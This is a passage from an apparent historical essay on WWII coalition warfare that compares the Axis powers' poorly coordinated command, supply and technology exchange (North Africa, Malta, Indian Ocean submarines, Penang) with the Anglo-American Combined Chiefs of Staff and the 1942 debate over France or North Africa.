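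Van Creveld has the better argument, because he relies on railway timetables and the condition of particular divisions rather than on what generals said later. Its weak point is that Brauchitsch did blame Yugoslavia in his order. The army might have had its lorries ready sooner if it had been working towards an earlier date. But even an extra three weeks would not obviously have won the campaign. German writers cited in the US Army study point out that Hitler and his generals wasted several weeks of the summer arguing over whether to make for Moscow. The German army also suffered very heavy losses long before the snow came. Germany lost troops and equipment in the Greek war that it could have used elsewhere, but that war probably did not decide the Russian campaign.

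### Who commanded in North Africa

When Rommel landed in Libya, he was formally under the Italian commander there, General Italo Gariboldi, who answered to Comando Supremo and Mussolini. General Ettore Bastico replaced Gariboldi in July 1941. Italian command made sense in principle, because Libya was an Italian colony and most of the troops were Italian. But Hitler had allowed Rommel to appeal to him against any Italian order that Rommel thought would endanger the German troops, and Rommel also reported directly to Berlin.

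Rommel tested the arrangement almost at once. His orders in the spring of 1941 were to hold a line and wait for a second German division, but he attacked at the end of March, and the British gave way. On 3 April Gariboldi came to his headquarters and demanded that he stop. Rommel later wrote that a signal from Berlin arrived during the argument and gave him complete freedom of action. Within about ten days he had surrounded Tobruk and reached the Egyptian border.

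In January 1942 Rommel went further and attacked without telling Bastico or Comando Supremo, because he did not trust the Italians to keep the secret. Cavallero flew out to insist that he halt, and Rommel answered that only Hitler could stop him. Cavallero kept back part of the Italian infantry, but Rommel still advanced more than 300 kilometres.

In December 1941 Hitler made Field Marshal Albert Kesselring Commander-in-Chief South and sent him to Italy with an air fleet, which was supposed to improve matters. Kesselring was under Mussolini's authority and received his instructions through Comando Supremo. The Germans had wanted him to have wider powers, but Cavallero resisted, so at first Kesselring commanded air units and could only advise Rommel. Britain and the United States put one officer in charge of both countries' forces in a theatre, but among the Axis forces in the Mediterranean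 it was often unclear who had the final say. In August 1942 the Italians placed Rommel directly under Comando Supremo, which removed Bastico from the chain of command but did not resolve the wider confusion over final authority.

OKW and Comando Supremo did not form a joint staff. Rintelen in Rome and Marras in Berlin carried messages between them, and Hitler and Mussolini settled the biggest questions by letter or at occasional meetings. HistoryNet's *Germany and the Axis Powers*, a review of a book by the military historian Richard DiNardo, lists other causes of trouble, including arrogant German liaison officers and Germany's consistent refusal to deliver promised supplies. Labanca, in *Ideology, Politics and Armaments in the Italian Strategy of the Tripartite Pact*, cautions that historians have studied German-Italian military relations surprisingly little. He attributes Italy's conduct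 in the wider alliance mainly to its wish to act independently and its weakness relative to Germany.

Mussolini spread his forces despite this weakness. In 1941 he sent an army corps to Russia, and in 1942 he enlarged it to an army of about 230,000 men, with thousands of vehicles that would have been far more useful in Africa. The Red Army destroyed most of it that winter.

### Convoys and combat units

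DiNardo nevertheless treats North Africa under Rommel as the major exception to a record of failure, and there is a good case for this. Nearly everything Rommel's army used crossed the Mediterranean in convoys that the Italian navy escorted, often with German air cover. Between June 1940 and January 1943, about 86 per cent of the cargo and more than 90 per cent of the men sent to Libya arrived.

The worst month for shipments to Libya was November 1941, when British ships, submarines and aircraft, many of them based on Malta, sank more than half the cargo. Germany had forces that Italy lacked and sent them in time, moving submarines and Kesselring's air fleet to the Mediterranean. German and Italian aircraft bombed Malta heavily, and in April 1942 almost all the cargo sent to Libya arrived.

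Italian and German units also fought well together. In November 1941 the Italian Ariete armoured division threw back a British armoured brigade at Bir el Gubi, and in May 1942 it joined the German panzer divisions in the attack that broke the British line at Gazala. Italian infantry and artillery held long stretches of the front. These units faced the same enemy every day and, whatever the official chain of command, mostly took orders from a single commander in battle.

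This comradeship had limits. Badoglio accuses the Germans of seizing Italian transport during the retreat from El Alamein and leaving the Italians behind. He had been out of office for two years at the time of the retreat, but DiNardo also describes German troops stealing supplies from their allies.

### Malta or Egypt

At the end of April 1942 Hitler, Mussolini and their commanders met near Salzburg and agreed on something close to a joint plan. Rommel would attack in Libya at the end of May, take Tobruk and stop at the Egyptian border. The air fleet would then turn to Malta, and in the summer an Italian and German force of nearly 100,000 men would capture the island by air and sea. Both countries trained troops for the landing.

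Rommel took Tobruk on 21 June, capturing about 33,000 prisoners and large stocks of fuel and lorries. He wanted to chase the beaten British army into Egypt before it could recover. The German Kesselring and the Italian Cavallero both disagreed, as did the naval staffs, and argued for keeping to the plan and taking Malta. Hitler had never had much faith in the Malta operation. He feared that the Italian fleet would fail to protect the landing and that the parachutists would be stranded, and his losses in Crete had made him wary of airborne attacks. He wrote to Mussolini that a chance like this came to a commander only once. Mussolini agreed, and they postponed the Malta operation until September, but it never took place. Mussolini then flew to Libya to be ready for a triumphal entry into Alexandria. According to Badoglio, he took an Arab horse and the sword of Islam with him.

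Rommel reached El Alamein, about 100 kilometres from Alexandria, with some 50 German tanks still working. He attacked on 1 July and failed to break through. His supplies now had to come from Tobruk, a small port within range of British bombers, or by road from Benghazi and Tripoli, much farther back. Malta recovered once Axis bombing eased, and by October aircraft and submarines were again sinking many of the supply ships, especially the tankers.

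Taking Malta might not have saved Rommel. The landing could easily have failed, and even if every convoy had got through, his army would still have depended on small ports and very long roads. But in April Germany and Italy had weighed these risks together, with their air, naval and supply officers taking part. In June Hitler and Mussolini abandoned the resulting plan in a few days at the urging of Rommel, who was supposed to be third or fourth in the chain of command.

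The British broke through at El Alamein in early November 1942, and the last German and Italian troops in Africa surrendered in Tunisia the following May. In July 1943, with the Allies already in Sicily, Mussolini met Hitler at Feltre in northern Italy. General Vittorio Ambrosio, who had succeeded Cavallero, had urged Mussolini to tell Hitler that Italy could not go on. According to Badoglio, Hitler talked for two hours about badly protected airfields, and Mussolini said nothing. The king had Mussolini arrested six days later.

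## Ships, submarines and technology between Europe and Asia

Germany, Italy and Japan had their best chance of joining their campaigns in the spring and summer of 1942. Britain was supplying its army in Egypt around the Cape of Good Hope and up the Red Sea, because Axis aircraft and submarines had made the Mediterranean too dangerous for most convoys. If Japanese ships had cut that route while Rommel was attacking, the British would have had to fight him with what they already had.

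### The Indian Ocean in 1942

Japanese carriers did enter the Indian Ocean that year. Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo's force sailed in late March, not in February as Dülffer states. It bombed Colombo on 5 April and Trincomalee, the naval base on the other side of Ceylon, on 9 April. His aircraft sank a British carrier and two heavy cruisers, while a second Japanese force attacked merchant ships off the east coast of India. The British withdrew much of their fleet to East Africa. Nagumo then turned for home, because the navy wanted his carriers in the Pacific.

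The raid came at the wrong time to help Rommel. The front in Libya was quiet in April, and by the time Rommel took Tobruk in June, Nagumo had lost four carriers at Midway. A raid two months later would have helped Germany and Italy far more, but there is no sign that anyone in Berlin, Rome or Tokyo tried to coordinate the timing.

Madagascar, off the coast of East Africa, was a French colony under the Vichy government, which had made peace with Germany. According to Dülffer, Vichy offered Japan bases there, and the Germans were reluctant because the island lay on their side of the 70-degree line. On 1 May the German naval staff noted in its war diary, now at the Internet Archive, that people in South Africa feared a Japanese occupation. The British, who feared it too, landed at Diego Suarez, the island's main harbour, on 5 May and took it within three days.

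At the end of May, Japanese midget submarines damaged the battleship *Ramillies* in the same harbour and sank a tanker. The submarines that had carried them there went on to sink 22 merchant ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *German Submarines Far East* (1961). One of these large submarines, I-30, continued to France, where its crew told the Germans that the northern Indian Ocean was full of ships sailing alone without escorts. The article ranks Germany's failure to attack this traffic among the greatest blunders of the war.

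That criticism is a little harsh on the Germans. I-30 arrived on 5 August, a month after Rommel had halted at El Alamein. Admiral Karl Dönitz, the U-boat commander, had only just begun to receive boats with enough range, and his other boats were sinking many ships off the American coast. His first group reached the Cape in October, when the British in Egypt already had the tanks they needed. The Japanese had a better opportunity because their submarines were already in the area, but they kept only a handful there, which sank ten ships between August and November.

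Some people in Rome and Tokyo saw how the two wars might connect. When Cavallero received the Japanese military mission on 3 August, he said that Japan's help to the Axis was mostly indirect but could become direct in the Indian Ocean. Labanca adds that the Japanese kept urging the Italians to take Malta, which Hitler and Mussolini had just put off in favour of Egypt. Germany and Japan also prepared declarations on a free India and a free Arabia, meant to start revolts in the lands between their armies, but never issued either one.

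### What Japan said about Midway

After losing four carriers in early June 1942, Japan could no longer send a large fleet west while the Americans were attacking in the Pacific. Its allies needed to know this, but Dülffer finds that Japan did not tell the Germans directly. On 11 June the Nazi Party newspaper reported that Japan had lost one carrier and the Americans two (translated by the German Propaganda Archive, 2019). According to an editor's note at Calvin University, readers of the German press had no idea of the scale of the defeat. A few days later Tokyo radio admitted slightly more, describing the losses at Midway and in the Aleutians as the navy's greatest so far in a broadcast to Germany (Wairarapa Times-Age, *Tokio Admission*, 1942).

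The Japanese navy also hid the losses from the Japanese public, so it probably did not set out to deceive Germany in particular. It was generally secretive, and according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, German attachés in Tokyo mostly heard about Japanese operations only after they had succeeded. But Germany could not plan with Japan without knowing what forces Japan had left. On 11 December 1942, six months after Midway, Ribbentrop was still urging Oshima to arrange a Japanese naval offensive in the Indian Ocean, which he called more important than an attack on the Soviet Union.

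The Japanese had similar complaints. That same month their mission in Rome gave Comando Supremo a paper, quoted by Labanca, stating that Japan's forces "do not currently have room to directly contribute to Axis operations". The mission also complained that the Japanese lacked information about the progress of the war in Europe. It advised Germany to go on the defensive in Russia and strengthen North Africa, and Cavallero responded by asking for rubber.

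### Rubber by rail and by sea

Southeast Asia produced about 85 per cent of the world's natural rubber in 1939. The Germans made a synthetic substitute called Buna, but not enough of it, and large Buna tyres tended to crack in the cold. They also wanted tungsten, which hardens steel and goes into armour-piercing shells, as well as tin and the malaria drug quinine.

Until 1941 such goods could reach Germany on the Trans-Siberian Railway, out of reach of the British blockade. Dülffer lists rubber, fats, chrome and manganese among the cargoes. Germany stopped relying on the route in the spring of 1941, when preparations for Barbarossa were well advanced, and the invasion then closed it. Hitler had thrown away the only safe connection with Japan for a campaign he expected to win within months. (Helmuth Wohlthat, a German trade negotiator who had arrived in Tokyo that April for a short visit,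 had to stay until the end of the war.)

Merchant ships acting as blockade-runners took over, sailing from East Asia to the French Atlantic coast, usually round Africa. After Japan's conquests, they could load directly in the rubber-growing countries. Between 1941 and 1944 they delivered 43,983 tons of natural rubber and 68,117 tons of other materials to Germany and Italy. This was the alliance's most useful contribution to the German war economy. It required little planning, since the Japanese had more rubber than they could use and the Germans provided nearly all the ships.

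Blockade-runners had to get past Allied patrols, which became much harder. According to Dülffer, fewer than half got through in 1942, and some of these were half empty. In late 1942 and early 1943, only one of six ships bound for Europe arrived. The last to get through reached France in November 1943 with enough rubber to keep German industry going for another year. In January 1944 the Allies sank the *Weserland*, which was carrying about 10,000 tons.

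Italy's leaders were even more preoccupied with rubber than the Germans were. In 1940 Japan had secretly agreed to send the Italian forces in East Africa supplies that included 6,000 tyres and 2,500 tons of aviation fuel. In September 1941 the tyre manufacturer Pirelli came to Comando Supremo to discuss what else Japan might provide. Labanca concludes from the war diary of Comando Supremo that its officers wanted raw materials from Japan far more than joint plans. The Italian air force flew an aircraft to Tokyo and back in the summer of 1942, but it carried no rubber, and Labanca dismisses the flight as propaganda.

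### The economic agreement of January 1943

The three powers had argued for most of 1942 about the terms of this trade. Japan had conquered colonies of countries Germany had defeated, and the Germans did not easily accept having to ask Japan for rubber from the Dutch and French colonies. Japanese officials were meanwhile pushing German firms out of the occupied territories. Japan also asked for far too much in return. Dülffer mentions a million tons of steel, 500,000 tons of shipping with German crews and a loan of a billion yen.

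On 20 January 1943 Germany and Japan finally signed an agreement on economic cooperation, and Italy and Japan signed a parallel one. Germany recognised Japan's economic control of the region and received preferential treatment there. In September the Japanese government also decided to stop forcing out German firms and to compensate them for their losses.

These were real concessions that would have been valuable in early 1942. By January 1943, the German army at Stalingrad was days from surrender. Most of the blockade-runners were failing to arrive, so Germany could hardly ship the rubber whose price it had settled.

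### Cargo under water

In early 1943 Hitler ordered a fleet of transport submarines. Dönitz wanted to keep U-boats for fighting and proposed using old Italian submarines first. Three of these reached Southeast Asia with cargo, but none brought any back to Europe. The navy cancelled the transport submarines in early 1944, leaving combat boats to carry the cargo. *German U-Boats in the Indian Ocean*, by Freiwald, who had commanded a U-boat in the region, says a medium-sized boat could carry about 147 tons, most of it tin. Nearly seventy such boats would have been needed to carry as much as the *Weserland*.

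| Route | Period | Tons sent | Tons that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface ships, Asia to Europe | 1941-44 | no reliable total | 112,100 |
| Submarines, Asia to Europe | 1944-45 | 2,606 | 611 |
| Submarines, Europe to Asia | 1944-45 | 2,070 | 869 |

Of the 611 tons that reached Europe, only 434 arrived in time for German factories to use. U-188, for example, docked at Bordeaux with about 100 tons of tin and 16 tons of tungsten on 19 June 1944, two weeks after the Allied landings in Normandy.

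Other counts differ somewhat. ibiblio's *U-boat operations in the Indian Ocean and the Far East*, a history by US Navy codebreakers, gives about 700 tons for Germany and 1,800 for Japan. The figure for Japan is probably too high because it adds up maximum estimates for different types of boat. On any count the amounts were tiny. According to the same history, a Japanese admiral said in October 1943 that Germany needed at least 3,000 tons of tungsten by the end of the year. Submarines had delivered no more than 300 tons by May 1945.

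Codebreaking accounts for a good part of the losses. Most of the submarines had to refuel at sea, and the Americans were reading the messages that arranged the meetings. In February and March 1944 British warships caught the two German tankers in the Indian Ocean, the *Charlotte Schliemann* and the *Brake*, and their crews scuttled them. Of the three submarines that had come to the *Brake* for fuel, only U-188 had taken on enough to continue to France.

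The Germans suspected a leak but trusted their own codes. Retired German admirals who commented on Freiwald's essay after the war thought that the Americans had been reading Japanese messages. The Allies were reading both countries' messages. If the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies' one-line summary of the book *Reluctant Allies* is right, the Germans found out during the war that the Allies had broken Japanese codes and did not tell Japan. This would be worse than Japan's silence about Midway, since a warning would have been easy to give and would have protected Germany's own submarines.

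The German navy certainly hid other dangers from the Japanese. In June 1943, as U-180 returned from a meeting with a Japanese submarine, the navy ordered the crew to reassure the Japanese about the voyage through the Bay of Biscay and under no circumstances to draw attention to "any special endangerment". Allied aircraft attacked U-180 the day before it reached port.

### Torpedoes, radar and jets

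Japan wanted German weapons from the start. In the winter of 1940-41 a Japanese military mission brought a long list of requests to Berlin, and senior naval officers and industrialists objected to handing over their best designs. Hitler's order of March 1941 to share generously did not end their resistance. The German navy still had doubts in January 1943, when Hitler decided to give Japan two modern U-boats to copy. The navy, apparently unaware that these were gifts, asked the Japanese for payment, and Hitler had to step in. In return, Japan gave Germany three old Italian submarines that the Germans had already repaired.

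Japan's most valuable secret was its oxygen torpedo, which burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of air. It ran much farther than foreign torpedoes and left hardly any wake. Before I-30 sailed for France in 1942, the navy replaced the submarine's oxygen torpedoes with an older model. The Germans got drawings of an aerial torpedo instead. Japan finally sent plans of the submarine version of the oxygen torpedo in 1943, when I-8 sailed for Brest.

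The following voyages carried some of the most important technology and people. Most of the details come from ibiblio's *Blockade Running U-boat Operations*.

| Submarine | Cargo or passengers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| I-30 | German radar, guns and torpedoes for Japan | Hit a mine off Singapore in October 1942; the radar went down with it |
| U-511 | Itself, as Hitler's first gift, and Vice Admiral Nomura | Reached Japan in August 1943 |
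| I-8 | A crew for the second gift submarine; on the way home, an engine and turbine plans | Returned safely in late 1943 |
| U-1224 | Itself, as the second gift, with the latest equipment | American ship sank it in the Atlantic in May 1944 |
| I-29 | Radar, a radar jammer, ten cipher machines and glider-bomb plans | American submarine sank it near Luzon in July 1944 |
| I-52 | Two tons of gold, 228 tons of metals and 14 technicians, bound for Europe | American aircraft sank it in the Atlantic in June 1944 |
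| U-864 | Parts and plans for rocket and jet aircraft | British submarine sank it off Norway in February 1945 |
| U-234 | Aircraft drawings, optical glass and German and Japanese experts | Surrendered to the Americans in May 1945 |

I-8 was the only Japanese submarine to complete the round trip. I-29 was lost after its passengers had left the boat at Singapore, but one of them flew on to Tokyo with some papers on the German rocket fighter and jet fighter. Japanese engineers had to work out most of the rest themselves. They built prototypes of both aircraft, which first flew in July and August 1945.

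In May 1944 Hitler ordered that Japan should receive patents or blueprints for all German industrial products, with no payment until after the war. Freiwald thought, probably rightly, that the Germans gave more than they got, and he doubted that the Japanese recognised the value of what they received. But the blueprints were of limited use to Japan, which by the summer of 1944 was short of the machine tools, alloys and time needed to build from them.

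### The base at Penang

The Japanese had a submarine base at Penang, an island port on the west coast of Malaya. The Germans were asking for facilities in the area by August 1942, when their naval attaché in Tokyo reported that the Japanese did not want them in Japan's zone. Some Japanese officers thought that sinkings in the Indian Ocean would mainly help Germany, and that U-boats would use up supplies Japan needed. The Japanese navy nevertheless agreed in early 1943, and the first U-boat docked at Penang in July.

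Eleven boats of the "Monsoon" group left Europe that summer to fight in the Indian Ocean and then use the new base. Five reached the Indian Ocean, and four went on to Penang. The Royal Australian Navy's *German U-Boat Operations in Australian Waters* credits them with sinking only eight ships on the way. Later groups did little better, and many of their boats never got out of the Atlantic.

By the end of the war Germany had assigned 57 submarines to the Indian Ocean, and they had sunk 151 ships. The number of submarines depends on what one counts, as Deutsches U-Boot-Museum's *The Voyage to the Far East* points out, and Freiwald gives 45. By the museum's count, 16 boats completed the voyage to Southeast Asia or Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute's article puts the ships sunk at about 935,000 gross tons, or some 6,200 per ship, which is about right for an ordinary freighter. Gross tons measure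 a ship's enclosed space, so the total doesn't show how much cargo was on board, although some later accounts read it as tons of cargo.

Penang also contributed little to the sinkings. By the same article's count, U-boats sank 116 ships in the ten months before the Monsoon group sailed and only 33 in the ten months after. (Its subtotals add up to more than 151, so they are best treated as rough.) The boats that did most of the damage came from Europe, refuelled from German tankers, and nearly all returned to Europe. Freiwald's figures also show a decline, from about 35,000 gross tons sunk per boat in the early operations off the Cape to about 11,000 in the last year. The Germans lost one boat for every 200,000 tons they sank in the early operations, and fourteen for the same tonnage by the end.

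At the base, the two navies got on badly over practical matters. The Japanese supplied diesel and lubricating oil so poor that they damaged engines. Japanese patrols were too weak to keep Allied submarines away from the harbour approaches, where at least five U-boats were lost. The German commander, Wilhelm Dommes, was a lieutenant commander who had to deal with Japanese admirals, and he could not get what he needed by asking as an equal. A German report of October 1944, quoted by ibiblio, contains the complaint that "everything must be begged" from the Japanese. Japanese shipyards were full of damaged Japanese ships, so the German crews did most of their own repairs and spent at least 70 days in port. Up to a quarter of a crew might have malaria.

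Freiwald is more forgiving, praising the Japanese submarine commander and the comfortable rest camps in the hills. He blames the failures on shortages and mistrust rather than ill will. His explanation is believable because the Japanese navy was also failing to protect its own merchant ships from the same enemy submarines.

The German and Japanese navies never set up a joint command. Staff in Germany directed the U-boats by radio, and Dommes had authority only near the bases. Freiwald thought a German admiral in the region might have done better if he had commanded both countries' submarines. Neither navy regularly gave the U-boats good information about enemy convoys and air patrols, and each commander had to find his own way into his patrol area.

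### Cooperation between losing powers

The historian Bernd Martin, quoted by Dülffer, wrote that German-Japanese attempts at cooperation succeeded only when both sides "were hopelessly engaged in a strategic defensive". This fits the bases, the economic agreement and the release of secret designs, which all came in 1943 or later, when the two countries were becoming more willing to help each other but losing the means to do so. It does not fit the shipment of goods, because the blockade-runners delivered more than 180 times as much cargo to Europe as the submarines of 1944-45, mostly while Germany and Japan still held the initiative or had only just lost it.

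Germany and Japan became more willing to help each other as the war turned against them. In 1941 and early 1942 both expected to win, so each saw the other as a future competitor for India, the Dutch colonies and the China trade. Once they were losing, this rivalry no longer mattered. Germany also had less reason to keep its weapon designs secret, since they would be of no use to it after a defeat. Helping Japan also became easier. After the Allies beat the U-boats in the North Atlantic in May 1943, Dönitz needed somewhere less dangerous to send them, and the Indian Ocean was an obvious choice whether or not it helped Japan.

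Even then the two navies rarely wanted the same thing at the same time. From September 1944 the Japanese, who had been unenthusiastic about Penang two years earlier, repeatedly asked for more U-boats to fight the Americans in the Pacific. They promised better patrols and suggested a combined command under Nomura, but the Germans now wanted their submarines at home. In April 1945 Dönitz cited a lack of fuel for the journey, and the Japanese offered to refuel any boat that got past Cape Town.

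Germany surrendered before he could reply. The Japanese took over the six German and former Italian submarines left in their ports and interned the crews. According to Freiwald, the Japanese fleet commander at Singapore first invited some of the German officers to a polite interview and assured them in all seriousness that Japan would reconquer Germany.

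## How Britain and the United States planned together

Britain and the United States were also separated by an ocean where enemy submarines operated, and they too disagreed about where to fight. But their staffs began planning how to fight together ten months before the United States entered the war. From January 1942 their service chiefs directed the joint war effort through a standing committee, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, which met about once a week.

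### The staff talks of 1941

In January 1941 British officers came to Washington to discuss how the two countries would fight together if the United States entered the war. The United States was still neutral, but British aircraft purchases had been competing with the US forces' own orders since 1938, according to *Coordination With Britain*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, and Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, insisted on secrecy because they feared that news of the talks might lead Congress to reject the lend-lease bill it was debating. The bill would let President Roosevelt supply Britain without immediate payment.

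The Americans were wary of the British delegation. They had sent London a long list of questions about British plans, and the British, fearing a leak, would not answer until the delegation was at sea. *British-American Plans*, another official history chapter, describes a sharp quarrel over Singapore. The British asked for four American heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier to help hold the base there. They admitted that they could protect Australia and New Zealand without Singapore, but wanted to keep it as a symbol of British power and as a way back into the South China Sea once the war in Europe was going better. The American army delegates told Marshall that agreeing would be "a strategic error of incalculable magnitude". The Americans refused to send ships to Singapore but offered to strengthen their Atlantic fleet so that the British could send more ships east.

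The British and American delegations finished their report, *United States-British Staff Conversations* (1941), on 27 March 1941, the day Matsuoka began his talks in Berlin. They agreed that Germany was the strongest enemy and that the Atlantic and Europe were the decisive theatre. If Japan entered the war, they would stay on the defensive in the Far East. They also promised to plan together continuously, exchange intelligence and send military missions to each other's capitals. The report even specified three intelligence officers and five shipping officers for the naval staff of the American mission in London.

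The report bound neither government. Roosevelt read it and sent it back on 7 June without approving or rejecting it, and Marshall decided that the army could go ahead tentatively. By then small missions were at work in London and Washington.

A follow-up meeting at Singapore in April was less successful. Its report, *American-Dutch-British Conversations* (1941), listed the Japanese moves that should bring a military response, such as an advance into Thailand west of 100 degrees east. The American service chiefs rejected the report that summer. The delegates in Washington had wanted an eventual offensive against Germany but had not tried to settle where or when it would begin, and this became the main dispute of 1942.

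### Germany first, after Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack put the agreement at risk, because many Americans now wanted to fight Japan above all. Churchill came to Washington with his service chiefs, and British and American officers met twelve times between 24 December 1941 and 14 January 1942, according to the Navy Department Library's *Conference Transcripts of the Allied Combined Chiefs of Staff*. On 31 December the United States and British Chiefs of Staff approved a strategy paper, *American-British Grand Strategy*, in which they called Germany "still the prime enemy" and its defeat "the key to victory". On the same day or the day before, Hitler approved the Axis military agreement, which did not rank enemies by priority.

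The Americans did not strictly follow the rule of defeating Germany first. Japan's conquests drew American ships and troops to the Pacific throughout 1942, and at the end of that year the US Army still had more men deployed against Japan than against Germany. But under the rule, anyone who wanted to send more to the Pacific had to justify it.

A British paper of 10 January also proposed leaving representatives in Washington to meet the American chiefs regularly. Both sides approved the idea four days later. The paper defined "joint" as referring to the army, navy and air force of one country, and "combined" as referring to the two countries together.

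### The committee and its staff

The Combined Chiefs of Staff first met on 23 January 1942, with four members from each country. According to *Organizing the High Command for World War II*, part of the US Army's official history, the Americans were Marshall, Stark, Admiral Ernest King of the US Fleet and General Henry Arnold of the army air forces. Stark left in March, and Admiral William Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, joined in July. The British service chiefs stayed in London with Churchill and sent instructions to a resident mission in Washington. Field Marshal Sir John Dill led the mission as Churchill's representative, and one officer spoke for each service.

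These men commanded forces or spoke directly for those who did, unlike the attachés on the Axis commissions. Their duties covered strategy, the war production programme, the allocation of munitions, and the shipping of troops and supplies overseas. Roosevelt approved their charter only on 21 April, three months after they started work.

The Americans had to reorganise to plan jointly with Britain. The chiefs of Britain's army, navy and air force already had a committee with its own planning staff. The American services had no body as strong, and in February 1942 they formed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, partly to avoid contradicting one another in front of the British.

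In the first half of 1942 the Combined Chiefs of Staff met on Tuesdays in a former Public Health Service building, according to the Marshall Foundation (2024). The American chiefs and the committees also had offices there, because Marshall wanted a real command post. The meeting at Potsdam on 24 July 1945 was the 200th, according to the Combined Chiefs' minutes, an average of slightly more than one a week for three and a half years. Most meetings took place in Washington, but the chiefs also met at the big conferences with Roosevelt and Churchill. The Navy Department Library holds the records of eight of these conferences, from Washington in December 1941 to Potsdam, and there was another in Washington in June 1942. HistoryNet notes that Germany never held a conference on strategy with all its allies.

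The committees below the chiefs did most of the detailed work. The table lists the main ones, taken from *External Relations*, a chapter in an administrative history of the US Navy Department.

| Body | Work |
|---|---|
| Combined Staff Planners | Drafted plans for operations and passed on papers from other committees |
| Combined Intelligence Committee | Supplied estimates of the enemy |
| Combined Military Transportation Committee | Advised the planners on shipping and presented the forces' needs |
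| Combined Communications Board | Coordinated radio and signals |
| Combined Meteorological Committee | Pooled weather reports, with members from four British Dominions |
| Munitions Assignments Board | Shared out finished weapons |
| Combined Administrative Committee | Dealt mostly with supply, from 1943 |
| Combined Civil Affairs Committee | Recommended policy for occupied territory, from July 1943 |

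The planners, three British and four American officers, wrote a paper on each question, which the chiefs discussed and amended. Roosevelt and Churchill approved papers that involved broad policy. The chiefs then gave orders to their own services, so neither country's army had to obey a foreign committee.

The weak point was the White House, where Roosevelt had no equivalent of the secretariat that recorded the decisions of Churchill's war cabinet and passed them on. Late in 1942 Marshall drafted a memorandum, which he never sent, saying that the American chiefs might get into serious difficulties because they did not know how the president had changed their drafts. In 1943 he complained to a colleague that a day or more could pass before the chiefs learned of an important conclusion.

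### Munitions, shipping and raw materials

Roosevelt and Churchill announced three boards on 26 January 1942 to share out the two countries' production and shipping. One of them, the Munitions Assignments Board, had branches in Washington and London. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, chaired the Washington branch, where officers of both countries allocated American-made weapons. During the conference, Marshall had told Roosevelt that he could not continue as chief of staff unless the board came under the Combined Chiefs, because he did not see how he could plan an operation if somebody else could refuse him the equipment for it.

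The other two boards were civilian. The Combined Shipping Adjustment Board arranged for each country to lend merchant ships to the other, although each kept control of its own fleet. The Combined Raw Materials Board divided imports such as rubber and tin, which had become much scarcer as Japan conquered Southeast Asia. Two more boards, for food and for production, followed in June.

The shipping board mattered most for strategy, because the allies were nearly always short of ships, which every plan needed. For the conference at Malta and Yalta in early 1945, the board and the military transportation committee prepared a single review of the cargo and troop shipping available for the rest of the year. Germany and Japan could not have produced such a review, because neither told the other what shipping it had.

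### One commander for each theatre

In the staff talks of 1941 the Americans insisted on keeping their forces under American command, because they did not want the British to split those forces into small groups and absorb them. But on 25 December 1941, with American, British, Dutch and Australian forces retreating separately in the Far East, Marshall proposed that one officer command all of them, on land, at sea and in the air.

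The British at first doubted the idea of a single commander, but by 10 January Roosevelt and Churchill had approved a directive for General Wavell, who had beaten the Italians in Egypt the winter before. Wavell took over on 15 January. Singapore fell a month later, and he gave up the command on 25 February, when most of the region had been lost. No commander could have saved it with the forces available, and the Allies kept the principle of unified command.

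In March the two countries divided the world into three areas. The United States took charge of the Pacific, Australia and China, and Britain of the Middle East and the rest of the Far East. The Combined Chiefs directed the war in the Atlantic and Europe themselves. They also supervised grand strategy in the British and American areas, so they could move ships or divisions from one area to another. The Axis powers had drawn a roughly similar line at 70 degrees east, but they had created no body with these powers.

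### France or North Africa

In the spring of 1942 Marshall tried to fill the gap that the staff talks had left. His planners wanted to put 48 divisions, about 60 per cent of them American, into north-western Europe by September 1943. If either the Soviet Union or Germany seemed about to collapse, a smaller force would land in France in the autumn of 1942, under the code name Sledgehammer. Marshall took the plan to London, and the British approved it on 14 April. But Meyer's *The Decision To Invade North Africa (TORCH)* reports that Marshall noticed most of the British had reservations, and that Churchill later wrote that he had thought Sledgehammer impractical.

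The Americans argued that France was on the shortest route to Germany, that both countries could bring their largest forces to bear there, and that nothing else would help the Soviet army as much. The British had already lost one campaign in France and wanted to wear the Germans down elsewhere first. They preferred French North Africa, where a landing might bring the French back into the war and would help reopen the Mediterranean to shipping. They would also have had to provide most of the troops for Sledgehammer, because the Americans could not get many men across the Atlantic before late autumn.

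New figures on landing craft and shipping strengthened the British case against Sledgehammer. The Americans had expected to have 2,698 landing craft of the main types, but by the end of June only 238 were in Britain or on the way. In mid-July American planners calculated that the available craft could land fewer than 16,000 men. The British minister of war transport reported that preparing the operation would tie up about 250,000 tons of shipping. Vice Admiral Lord Louis Mountbatten, who was in charge of amphibious training, added that it would interrupt the training of every other landing force. The British chiefs advised their government on 2 July that "if we were free agents" they could not recommend going ahead. On 8 July the war cabinet told its mission in Washington that it would not mount the operation and hoped the Americans would agree to an operation in North Africa.

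Marshall and King replied with a threat on 10 July, advising Roosevelt that if the British would not fully support the plan for France, the United States should stay on the defensive against Germany and "strike decisively against Japan". Roosevelt asked for details of this Pacific plan by that afternoon, and they had to admit they did not have one. They also estimated that the available shipping could move only about 40,000 soldiers a month to the Pacific, compared with 100,000 across the Atlantic. Roosevelt rejected the idea on 14 July. He disliked giving the British an ultimatum, and he argued that beating Japan would not defeat Germany, whereas beating Germany would mean the end of Japan.

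It is unclear how serious Marshall's threat to turn to the Pacific was. He wrote that his object was to force the British to concentrate against Germany, which sounds like a bluff. But he also wrote that he would carry out the threat if this failed, and his supply staff worked out how to send 40 air groups and 12 divisions to the Pacific. *The Elimination of the Alternatives*, a chapter of the army's official history, treats the proposal as a logical extension of his earlier thinking. He wanted one main front, and thought even the Pacific was better than a long campaign in the Mediterranean.

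Roosevelt sent Marshall, King and Hopkins to London with orders to agree on some operation in which American ground troops would fight in 1942. For three days they argued for a landing on the Cherbourg peninsula. The British chiefs answered that they could not hold a bridgehead there through the winter, and on 22 July the Americans reported deadlock. According to the diary of General Sir Alan Brooke, the head of the British army, Roosevelt had secretly told Churchill that there would be no western front in 1942 and that he was steering his own chiefs towards North Africa.

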